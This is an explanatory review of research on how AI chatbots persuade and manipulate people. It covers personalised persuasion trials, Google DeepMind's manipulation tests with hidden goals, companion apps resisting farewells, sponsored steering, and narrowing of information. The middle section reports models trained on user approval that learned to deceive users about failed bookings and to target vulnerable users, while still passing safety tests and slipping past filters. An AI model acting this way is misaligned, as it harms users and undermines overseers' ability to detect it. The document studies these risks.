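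In the donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the recipient consistently did worse than generic ones. Appeals that matched the recipient raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. A matched message can therefore beat a mismatched one only because the mismatched one puts people off. That would still matter to a campaign that risks sending the wrong message, but beating a mismatched message isn't evidence that a matched message beats a generic one.

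### The GPT-4 debates and their correction

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion in conversations rather than single messages. The researchers recruited 900 people in the United States for 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

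The researchers then estimated the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side. The table compares three kinds of opponent with the baseline, a human opponent with no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
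| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81% figure combines two changes, since the opponent is both a machine and better informed. Comparing the two GPT-4 rows isolates the value of the information and gives an advantage of about 49% ($1.812 / 1.219 \approx 1.49$). The original article reported this difference as significant ($P = 0.04$), but in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew the claim of significance in September 2026 after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is +48.7% (interval −2.9% to +127.6%, $P = 0.07$), and they now write that this comparison alone can't establish any advantage for personalisation.

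With 150 debates for each type of opponent, the experiment was too small to distinguish no benefit from a doubling of the odds, so it doesn't show that personalisation fails and is consistent with either side of the dispute. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, cites the 81% figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data, a claim that even the uncorrected article didn't make.

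Participants tended to move towards the side they were assigned to argue, except in debates against GPT-4 with personal data. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore reflect only that participants did not become more committed to that side. The human opponents were ordinary paid participants arguing under time pressure, so the baseline is weak evidence of how skilled persuaders would perform.

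*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared how persuasive language models and humans are. The average difference was practically zero (a standardised effect of 0.02, $P = 0.53$), but results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. The pooled result provides very little evidence about personalisation, because only one of its 12 estimates, from Salvi and colleagues, involved a personalised chatbot.

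### The largest trial

Hackenburg and Margetts found in an experiment that tailoring political messages to people's demographics didn't make the messages more persuasive. The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against overinterpreting this result, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). Their experiment had tested one model with one style of prompt, and they expected other methods to find an effect.

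A much larger follow-up, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), reported three experiments with 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once. Nineteen models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

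The team personalised the chatbots in three ways:

- In the first experiment, the prompt included the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it.
- In the second, the researchers trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with personal information. This included the rating and explanation plus nine further items, such as age, party, ideology and trust in AI.
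- In the second and third, a reward model with access to the same information scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the winner.

Across all methods, personal information added 0.43 percentage points (0.22 to 0.64) to an average shift of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The next table compares this with other changes the team tested.

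| Change | Points added | Shift without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the system personal information | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of open Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
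| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version, not the August 2024 one | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Holding a conversation with GPT-4o, not reading a 200-word message | 2.94 | 6.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training, the adjustment of a model after its initial training, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Those figures are maximums, while the personalisation figure is an average, so comparing them slightly overstates the difference. With commercial models, the team's own reward model increased persuasiveness only slightly more than personal information did. But the gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o, which are the same size and differ in OpenAI's post-training, was about eight times the effect of personalisation.

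The trial does show that personalisation works, because the interval excludes zero. Small shifts may also matter when a system talks to millions of people. The effects of conversation can last, with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remaining a month later. The main doubt about real-world relevance is whether people would spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot if nobody paid them.

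### Why the results differ

Personalisation can only help if different people respond best to different messages. Write $\tau_i(m)$ for how far message $m$ moves person $i$ in an audience of $N$ people. The most that perfect fitting could add to the best single message is then:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_m \tau_i(m) \; - \; \max_m \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tau_i(m)$$

Tailoring arguments to individuals gains nothing if everyone responds best to the same argument, however detailed the profiles are. Suppose instead that half of an audience moves 10 points after hearing an argument about cost and 6 after one about fairness, and the other half does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument moves the average person 8 points, while sending each person the argument that works best on them moves the average person 10. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their small effect as a sign that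 people's responses to political arguments differ only a little. Taste in phone ads may well vary more with personality, which would help to explain the results of Matz and colleagues.

How much personal data adds also depends on how strong the generic message is. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so it had to choose which issues to raise. They suspect that personal data changed that choice, since its writing style hardly differed. A chatbot that has nine minutes with a user can raise several issues and see which ones interest them, so knowing in advance where to start probably helps it less.

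The control group in the *Science* trial also received some personalisation. Its "non-personalised" chatbots had no information about participants beforehand, but they could read everything participants wrote during the exchange. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation, and don't measure how much chatbots gain from adapting to people as they talk.

The personal information used in studies ranges from one personality trait to a person's own explanation of their view. Neither Salvi nor Hackenburg and their colleagues gave a model anything like the record that ChatGPT's memory builds up over months, which might reveal which worries influence someone or whose advice they follow. Some evidence suggests that the effects of tailoring build up over time. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) found no detectable link between fitting a single message to someone's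 personality and how they rated it, but people who received a larger share of fitted messages saw the messages as more personal overall. This finding concerns perception rather than persuasion. Trials of long-term memory may or may not show that it makes models more persuasive, and the newest models in the *Science* trial date from the first half of 2025.

Finally, the experiments measure different outcomes. In the strictest of the studies by Matz and colleagues, people rated matched messages more highly, but matching had no significant effect on what they said they would pay or donate. An effect on whether people call an ad persuasive isn't comparable to an effect on what they believe or do, and at least some of the published disagreement comes from treating the two as equivalent.

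### Persuasive chatbots and accuracy

Profiles explain little of why some chatbots are more persuasive than others. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main reason is the amount of information the chatbots give. They tested eight prompting strategies, including storytelling, and the one that asked for facts and evidence worked best. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing both did worse than a prompt that only said to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

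Giving people relevant facts is the core of rational persuasion, but only if the facts are true. The study used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims. In a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It found that 81% of claims were more accurate than not. The share fell when models were told to use facts and evidence. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with other prompts.

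Other changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version in place of August 2024's | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model added to Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
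| Largest Llama model told to use made-up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The last row suggests that false claims don't make a model more persuasive. Telling a model to fabricate made its claims less accurate but no more convincing, and the number of false claims had no detectable positive effect on persuasion once the team accounted for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pushed to give more facts runs out of accurate ones. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information, chatbots made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. These combinations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those initially opposed.

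A user has little chance of checking twenty claims in nine minutes, so the practical danger is an argument that sounds honest but has errors scattered through it. A system can make such an argument without knowing anything about the user.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupils

Profiles describe what a person is generally like, while sensors could show how they react from one moment to the next. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger effect from this moment-to-moment information. In the study, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in heart-rate and pupil sensors. Each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the participant had chosen. In two of these, the software gave the model figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during their last turn. Participants learned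 about this only halfway through.

While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it received the signals (0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, their own opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side with sensing than without (0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After participants learned about the sensing, the gap in ratings narrowed to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. There was no clear evidence that the effect on opinions changed. But disclosure always came at the midpoint, so fatigue or familiarity could also have lowered the ratings.

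The results don't establish that the chatbot read people's feelings. With sensing on, the model received the signals together with instructions to infer the user's state, choose a tone and adapt. With sensing off, it got neither. The instructions may have changed its style whatever the signals were, and fewer of its replies contained questions with sensing on (68%, against 92% with it off). In a pilot test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both signals and instructions, in 15% with the instructions alone and in 3% with the signals alone. The combination therefore altered the replies, but the pilot doesn't show that the model judged users' feelings correctly. A better control would give the model another person's heartbeat with the same instructions. Until someone runs that test with more people, the finding is an early warning about a possible technique.

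### Manipulation on instruction

These experiments all measure persuasion of any kind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to test manipulation specifically, meaning influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, investments and food supplements.

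The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky fund, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative techniques. The second talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and that was warned not to deceive or invent information. The third read cards with one-sided arguments and had no contact with an AI.

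The team recorded whether participants' existing beliefs grew stronger in the intended direction, or flipped to it if they had started on the other side. It then gave them chances to act by signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser, or spending part of their bonus payment on a donation, an investment or a supplement trial. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed their money was at stake.

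| Topic | Belief grew stronger | Belief flipped | Signed or sought advice | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both AI groups above cards, instructed manipulation highest | Both AI groups above cards | No significant difference | Both AI groups above cards |
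| Health | Hidden goal alone below cards | Instructed manipulation above both other groups | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model cautious and repetitive on health, and participants did rate it as less knowledgeable and less engaging there. The cards were also unusually convincing in the health studies, where they were reviews from other users, so they were harder for the AI to outperform.

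A comparison with cards can't show that manipulation works, because the AI groups also had a conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues found more persuasive than static text. Comparing the two AI groups is more informative. Akbulut and colleagues report that explicit instructions to manipulate had an advantage over a hidden goal alone on only two of the twelve outcomes. Yet those instructions greatly changed what the model wrote. In the policy studies, an automated judge found at least one of eight manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies from the instructed model, compared with 8.8% from the model with only a hidden goal.

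More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less successful at influencing users, while those in which it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings were more successful. These are correlations, not corrected for the number of tests, and the model may have appealed to fear because the user was already resisting. Even so, counting manipulative phrases doesn't measure how much people's beliefs change, and measuring only belief change misses failed attempts at manipulation.

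Results in India also differed significantly from those in the US or UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health topics, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. That makes it risky to generalise from trials like the *Science* one, which used only British participants.

Both versions of the model had a covert aim, and no group talked to an assistant that was simply trying to answer a question. The 8.8% figure therefore shows that a model with something to promote sometimes uses manipulative techniques without being told to, not how often Gemini manipulates people in ordinary use. This finding is most relevant to businesses or campaigns that give a chatbot a hidden agenda. The model also had no profile of the participant, and the researchers list highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people as a topic for future research.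 Participants knew little about the invented funds and supplements, which probably made their views easier to shift than settled beliefs about their own savings or health.

According to the literature review in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), Potter and colleagues found that politically biased models shifted users' opinions even when nobody had designed them to do so. A biased model can therefore influence people who keep asking it questions, even if it has no hidden goal or instruction to persuade.

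## Manipulation that arises from pursuing approval, engagement or sales

In Google DeepMind's experiments, the model promoted a fund or a supplement because the researchers had told it to. Training can produce similar behaviour without that instruction. If developers reward a model for thumbs-up ratings, time spent in an app or purchases, training reinforces whatever increases them. In some conversations, flattery, guilt-tripping or lying will increase them more than good advice does.

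Personal information makes the problem worse, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a harmful answer raises the average rating by $a$ among susceptible users and lowers it by $b$ among everyone else, and that susceptible users make up a share $s$ of the total. A model that treats everybody alike gains from the harmful answer only if

$$s\,a > (1-s)\,b$$

If 2% of users are susceptible, a model gains from giving everyone the harmful answer only if $a$ is more than 49 times as large as $b$, so the disapproval of ordinary users protects the susceptible ones. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give the harmful answer only to susceptible users. It then gains $s\,a$, which is positive however small that group is.

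### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of manipulation arising from the pursuit of approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their test conversations. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and language models also played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on individual replies marked good or bad, the form that thumbs-up data takes. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings.

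| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | Having taken the step, which the simulation made pleasant | To leave out the drawbacks |
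| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. But at first every simulated user gave ratings that could be exploited, which is unrealistic for therapy-style talk because many people value being told a hard truth. The team therefore split those users into two groups by giving each user a short background. It implied either that they were gullible and over-dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Only the gullible, dependent users rewarded harmful encouragement.

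Even when that group made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving properly with the other 98%. The result held when the backgrounds didn't include the word "gullible". Any detail that predicts who will reward a bad answer can apparently serve as the cue.

### Fixes that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

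The second fix used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried several versions, including a detailed list of principles and a five-point harm scale. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from making false claims about failed bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter often missed. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the obvious cases, but the model could still learn harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained.

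Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model. This is expected, because a test can't trigger the behaviour unless it includes the kind of user the model targets.

### How far the result carries over

The same problems appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version, so they aren't limited to one small model. The bigger limitation is that no real people took part. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic.

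Evidence from real people supports parts of the mechanism. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether their answers were correct. Real voters on Chatbot Arena also favoured answers that gave unwarranted support on moral and personal questions, which makes the simulated ratings more believable. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also fits the mechanism, though the use of thumbs-up ratings was only one of its changes.

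Other results suggest that the effect may be much weaker under ordinary conditions. In Meta's training experiment, emphasising values such as supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement only slightly. Unlike the simulated users, the judge in that experiment had no built-in preference for harmful answers. None of these studies shows a commercial chatbot singling out susceptible users, and in the GPT-4o episode the model flattered users in general.

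### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

People use companion chatbots mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The makers earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they have a reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye, which happened in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of real chats.

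The team tested six apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said it was leaving, and two people coded the app's reply. The apps' replies were real but the farewells were simulated, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". Across five apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates of 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

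De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to quit the app or criticise it to others.

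| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Restraint (the character grabs the user's arm) | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 | 52.0 |
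| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 | 62.1 |

All five replies kept people longer than a plain goodbye. The abstract's "up to 14×" best matches the increase in messages, while time rose about sixfold at most. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Guilt didn't either, perhaps because they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger led people to write more messages, usually to object, but not to stay longer. Of those who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely.

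The most effective reply is also the most worrying, because people recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye but were not measurably more inclined to quit or complain. A company that tracked only session length and complaints would see longer sessions and no increase in complaints. A reward based on those two numbers would favour this tactic over the needy one, which people resent.

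The audit can't show why the apps behaved this way. De Freitas and colleagues attribute it to design, but the models may also have imitated fiction or followed personalities that users had written for them. The replies didn't depend on personal information, since they appeared after four exchanges in a fresh chat. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The measured delays were short, and the study didn't test whether people used the apps more over weeks or months.

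### What companies do with conversations

Advertising gives the companies behind general-purpose chatbots a commercial motive too. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and by August had launched them in countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see the ads. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) says that revenue reportedly reached an annual rate of roughly $100 million within six weeks of the pilot's start. It also notes that in May 2025 Google extended advertising to the desktop version of AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries.

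OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the system always uses the current conversation to choose an ad, and can also use past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads if the user has personalisation switched on. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a dedicated language model that infers what the user wants over several turns and runs an auction among advertisers. The same kind of profile that shapes an answer can therefore help select the ad beneath it.

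OpenAI promises that ads don't influence answers and that the two run on separate systems. It labels the ads, keeps them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers also don't see the search queries OpenAI's system generates to match ads to a conversation.

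Advertisers can still target ads at particular people. For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) bought two test ads for the news site 404 Media and found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI replied that it deletes the files after processing and that a list must match at least 25,000 users before advertisers can target the people on it. Lists with fewer matches can only be used to exclude people from seeing an ad.

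In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, the independent researcher Buchodi (2026) traced a cookie that lets OpenAI connect visits to advertisers' websites with a ChatGPT account. The tests show that OpenAI can link the two, but not that it uses the link to choose ads or answers. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports a finding by the Spanish research institute IMDEA that most of the chatbots it examined leak some conversation details to third parties.

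Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's chats with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see on its other platforms, so someone who discusses hiking may see ads for boots. Meta (2025) says it doesn't use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and several other sensitive topics to show ads. Users can adjust their ad preferences but can't opt out of this use of their chats, according to Fortune's *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025).

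### Whether people notice sponsored advice

OpenAI's ads sit below the answer, but an ad can also be part of it. *LERA* (2026) describes an auction in which a language model is instructed to work the winning brand into its reply "smoothly and coherently". In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), two of whom worked on the GPT-4 debates, later tested how well this kind of steering works. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book using either a search engine or one of five leading models, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

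Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The detection score is the share of the named books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no steering.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, listed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
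| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The instruction to persuade made the difference, as changing from search to chat had no significant effect by itself. Telling people about the promotion through a warning and labels gave them little protection, lowering the share by a non-significant 5.7 points. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still clearly more persuasive than search.

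OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's current ads out of the answer, so these figures show what could happen if a company dropped that separation. The experiment also measured steering more than harm, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average. Persuaded participants were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, and only about 5 percentage points fewer kept it after learning of the promotion.

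AI models can recommend a sponsored product even when it is a bad deal. In an earlier study that *Just Ask for a Table* builds on, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight about twice as expensive as the alternative when the operator's instructions gently favoured it. Users can resist this quite easily with a short request, such as asking for a table. The most effective request tested cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users have to think of asking, and they may not notice the bias. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of people noticed any bias without a warning when a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

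### Do companies optimise for engagement?

Critics often say that AI companies train chatbots to maximise engagement, meaning how much and how often people use them. OpenAI denies this for ChatGPT. In its ad principles, published in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it says "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and promises to put trust and user experience ahead of revenue. In March 2026 the company added that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures.

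The public record shows a narrower set of targets. OpenAI has acknowledged using thumbs-up ratings, which measure approval, in training. According to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), it chooses ads by their "expected relevance and outcomes", and in October 2026 it expanded its tools for measuring what ads achieve. OpenAI also publicises its number of weekly users, but this doesn't show that it trains its models to increase that number.

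The remaining claims are inferred from companies' incentives. Battelle (2026) argues in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* that once OpenAI sells ads by the click, advertisers can compare it with Google and Meta, and it will have to change its products if its ads perform worse. This is plausible, though OpenAI could improve its ad system without changing the chatbot. More conversation on the free plan also creates more chances to show ads, whatever the company intends. The case is stronger for companion apps, because their replies to farewells do prolong use, but the evidence still comes from the apps' behaviour and business models, not from records of their training.

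OpenAI's denial is also narrower than it may seem, because a company can avoid optimising for time and still reward ratings, return visits or subscriptions. The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to exploit susceptible users when it was rewarded only for their approval, not for keeping them in the conversation.

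## How personalised answers narrow information and displace other people

A chatbot can change what someone believes by affecting which other views they encounter, even if it doesn't flatter them or sell them anything. Its answers may contain fewer opposing views than a page of search results, and asking it for advice may replace conversations with people who would have disagreed. Either could lead to epistemic isolation. Experiments have found evidence of parts of both processes, mostly as small effects over minutes or weeks. Few of these effects depend on the chatbot having stored information about the user.

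### How the wording of a question narrows the answer

People often build an opinion into a question. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them may search for "caffeine dangers", and a search engine designed to return relevant pages will return pages about dangers. In *The Narrow Search Effect*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found this pattern on both Google and ChatGPT, for beliefs about subjects including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy. The research covered 21 studies with 9,906 participants (Price, *Journal Article*, 2025). Prompting people to correct for their narrow searches did little. Changing the software to give broader results worked better, and participants rated those results just as useful and relevant, according to Scientific American.

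Chat seems to strengthen the habit. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research a controversial topic, such as whether to cancel student debt, and then write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents, which contained a balanced mix of views. The researchers classified every query and calculated how far each person's questions leaned towards their existing opinion:

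$$\text{one-sidedness} = \frac{\text{queries favouring the person's view} - \text{queries against it}}{\text{all queries}}$$

The average share of leaning questions was 1.5% with web search, 15.0% with the plain chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave links. People asked the chatbots longer and more opinionated questions, such as "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities." They made fewer than four queries each on average, so the difference is roughly one extra leaning question for every two people.

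Chatbot users didn't shift further towards their original opinion than web searchers did, and their essays were no more one-sided. But when they later read one article from each side, they favoured the one they already agreed with by a wider margin than the searchers did.

### Answers that fit the user's viewpoint

Even a neutral question can get a narrow answer if the system has inferred the user's opinions. Perspective sycophancy, in which a model explains an issue from the user's point of view, is a mild example. *The Governance & Behavioral Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Hypercustomization Capabilities* by Abels, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2025) describes a more thorough version, hypercustomisation, in which a system continually tailors its responses to a person's stated and unstated preferences.

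Hypercustomisation may feed confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that fits what one already believes. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*, argue that tailored answers could reinforce mistaken beliefs about health and obscure the medical consensus. For example, a user who blames a vaccine for their tiredness might ask about "vaccine fatigue", get an answer shaped by earlier chats on the subject, and take it as confirmation. This is a prediction based on parallels with how people search the web, not a measurement of chatbot use.

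Sharma's team tested something close to it by giving 148 more people chatbots biased towards or against the opinion they already held. The table compares these chatbots with the systems from the first experiment, combining the two neutral chatbots. The last column shows how much more people agreed with an article on their own side than with an opposing one, using a five-point scale for each.

| System | One-sidedness of queries | Shift towards original opinion (six-point scale) | One-sidedness of essay | Preference for own side's article |
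|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.5% | 0.03 | 35.4% | 0.80 |
| Neutral chatbot | 15.6% | 0.00 | 34.8% | 1.84 |
| Chatbot biased towards the user's view | 42.9% | 0.27 | 51.7% | 2.44 |
| Chatbot biased against the user's view | 12.3% | 0.08 | 15.6% | 1.51 |

People's questions were nearly three times as one-sided with the agreeing chatbot as with the neutral one. Its effects on opinions and essays were weaker and not statistically significant ($P = 0.053$ and $0.09$). The disagreeing chatbot didn't lead people to ask more balanced questions. Participants noticed its bias, but they didn't rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. Users may therefore be unlikely to notice this narrowing. The model dates from 2023, and the researchers created the bias deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial chatbots are biased this way.

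A newer experiment, reported in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), separated the effects of shared opinions from those of shared personality. In it, 1,000 people in the United Kingdom spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as higher taxes for the rich with a version of GPT-5. The software randomly made the model outgoing or reserved and randomly assigned it a side on the topic. Some people therefore got a matching assistant by chance, not because the model had adapted to them.

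People rated a model that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching the model's personality to the user's had no such benefit. Introverts trusted a reserved model less than extraverts did, while both groups rated an outgoing model about equally.

Yet the models that disagreed with people changed their opinions more. People who already agree with a model have less reason to move, although only 3% of participants were at the end of the opinion scale and couldn't move further. How persuasive people think a model is, then, is evidently a poor guide to its influence. These results suggest that if companies adapt assistants to maximise trust or satisfaction, the assistants will end up agreeing with their users. The users would then meet fewer of the arguments most likely to change their minds.

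### One answer in place of many sources

A written summary can narrow what people see even if the system has no information about them. *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, a scoping review of research on patients, notes that people with health questions often get a single coherent response instead of a set of sources to compare. This format is now common in search too. Google showed an AI summary for about 97% of the queries tested in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), whether in Chinese or English.

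Readers seldom open the sources that an AI summary cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans and found that they clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to Google's AI summaries. Many may have wanted only a quick fact, so the figure doesn't show how often they missed something important.

The sources behind the summaries also differ from those in ordinary search results. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that AI search linked more often to the thousand most visited websites and less often to obscure ones. According to the Baidu and Google audit, an answer with several references doesn't necessarily draw on a wide range of sources. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that different systems could answer the same query with different sources and framing.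 It didn't test whether users notice these differences or change their views because of them.

Other experiments suggest that summaries do influence people. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answered health questions less accurately when the AI summary above the results was wrong. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that summaries also affected opinions, but participants saw static mock-ups with no working links, so they couldn't check anything.

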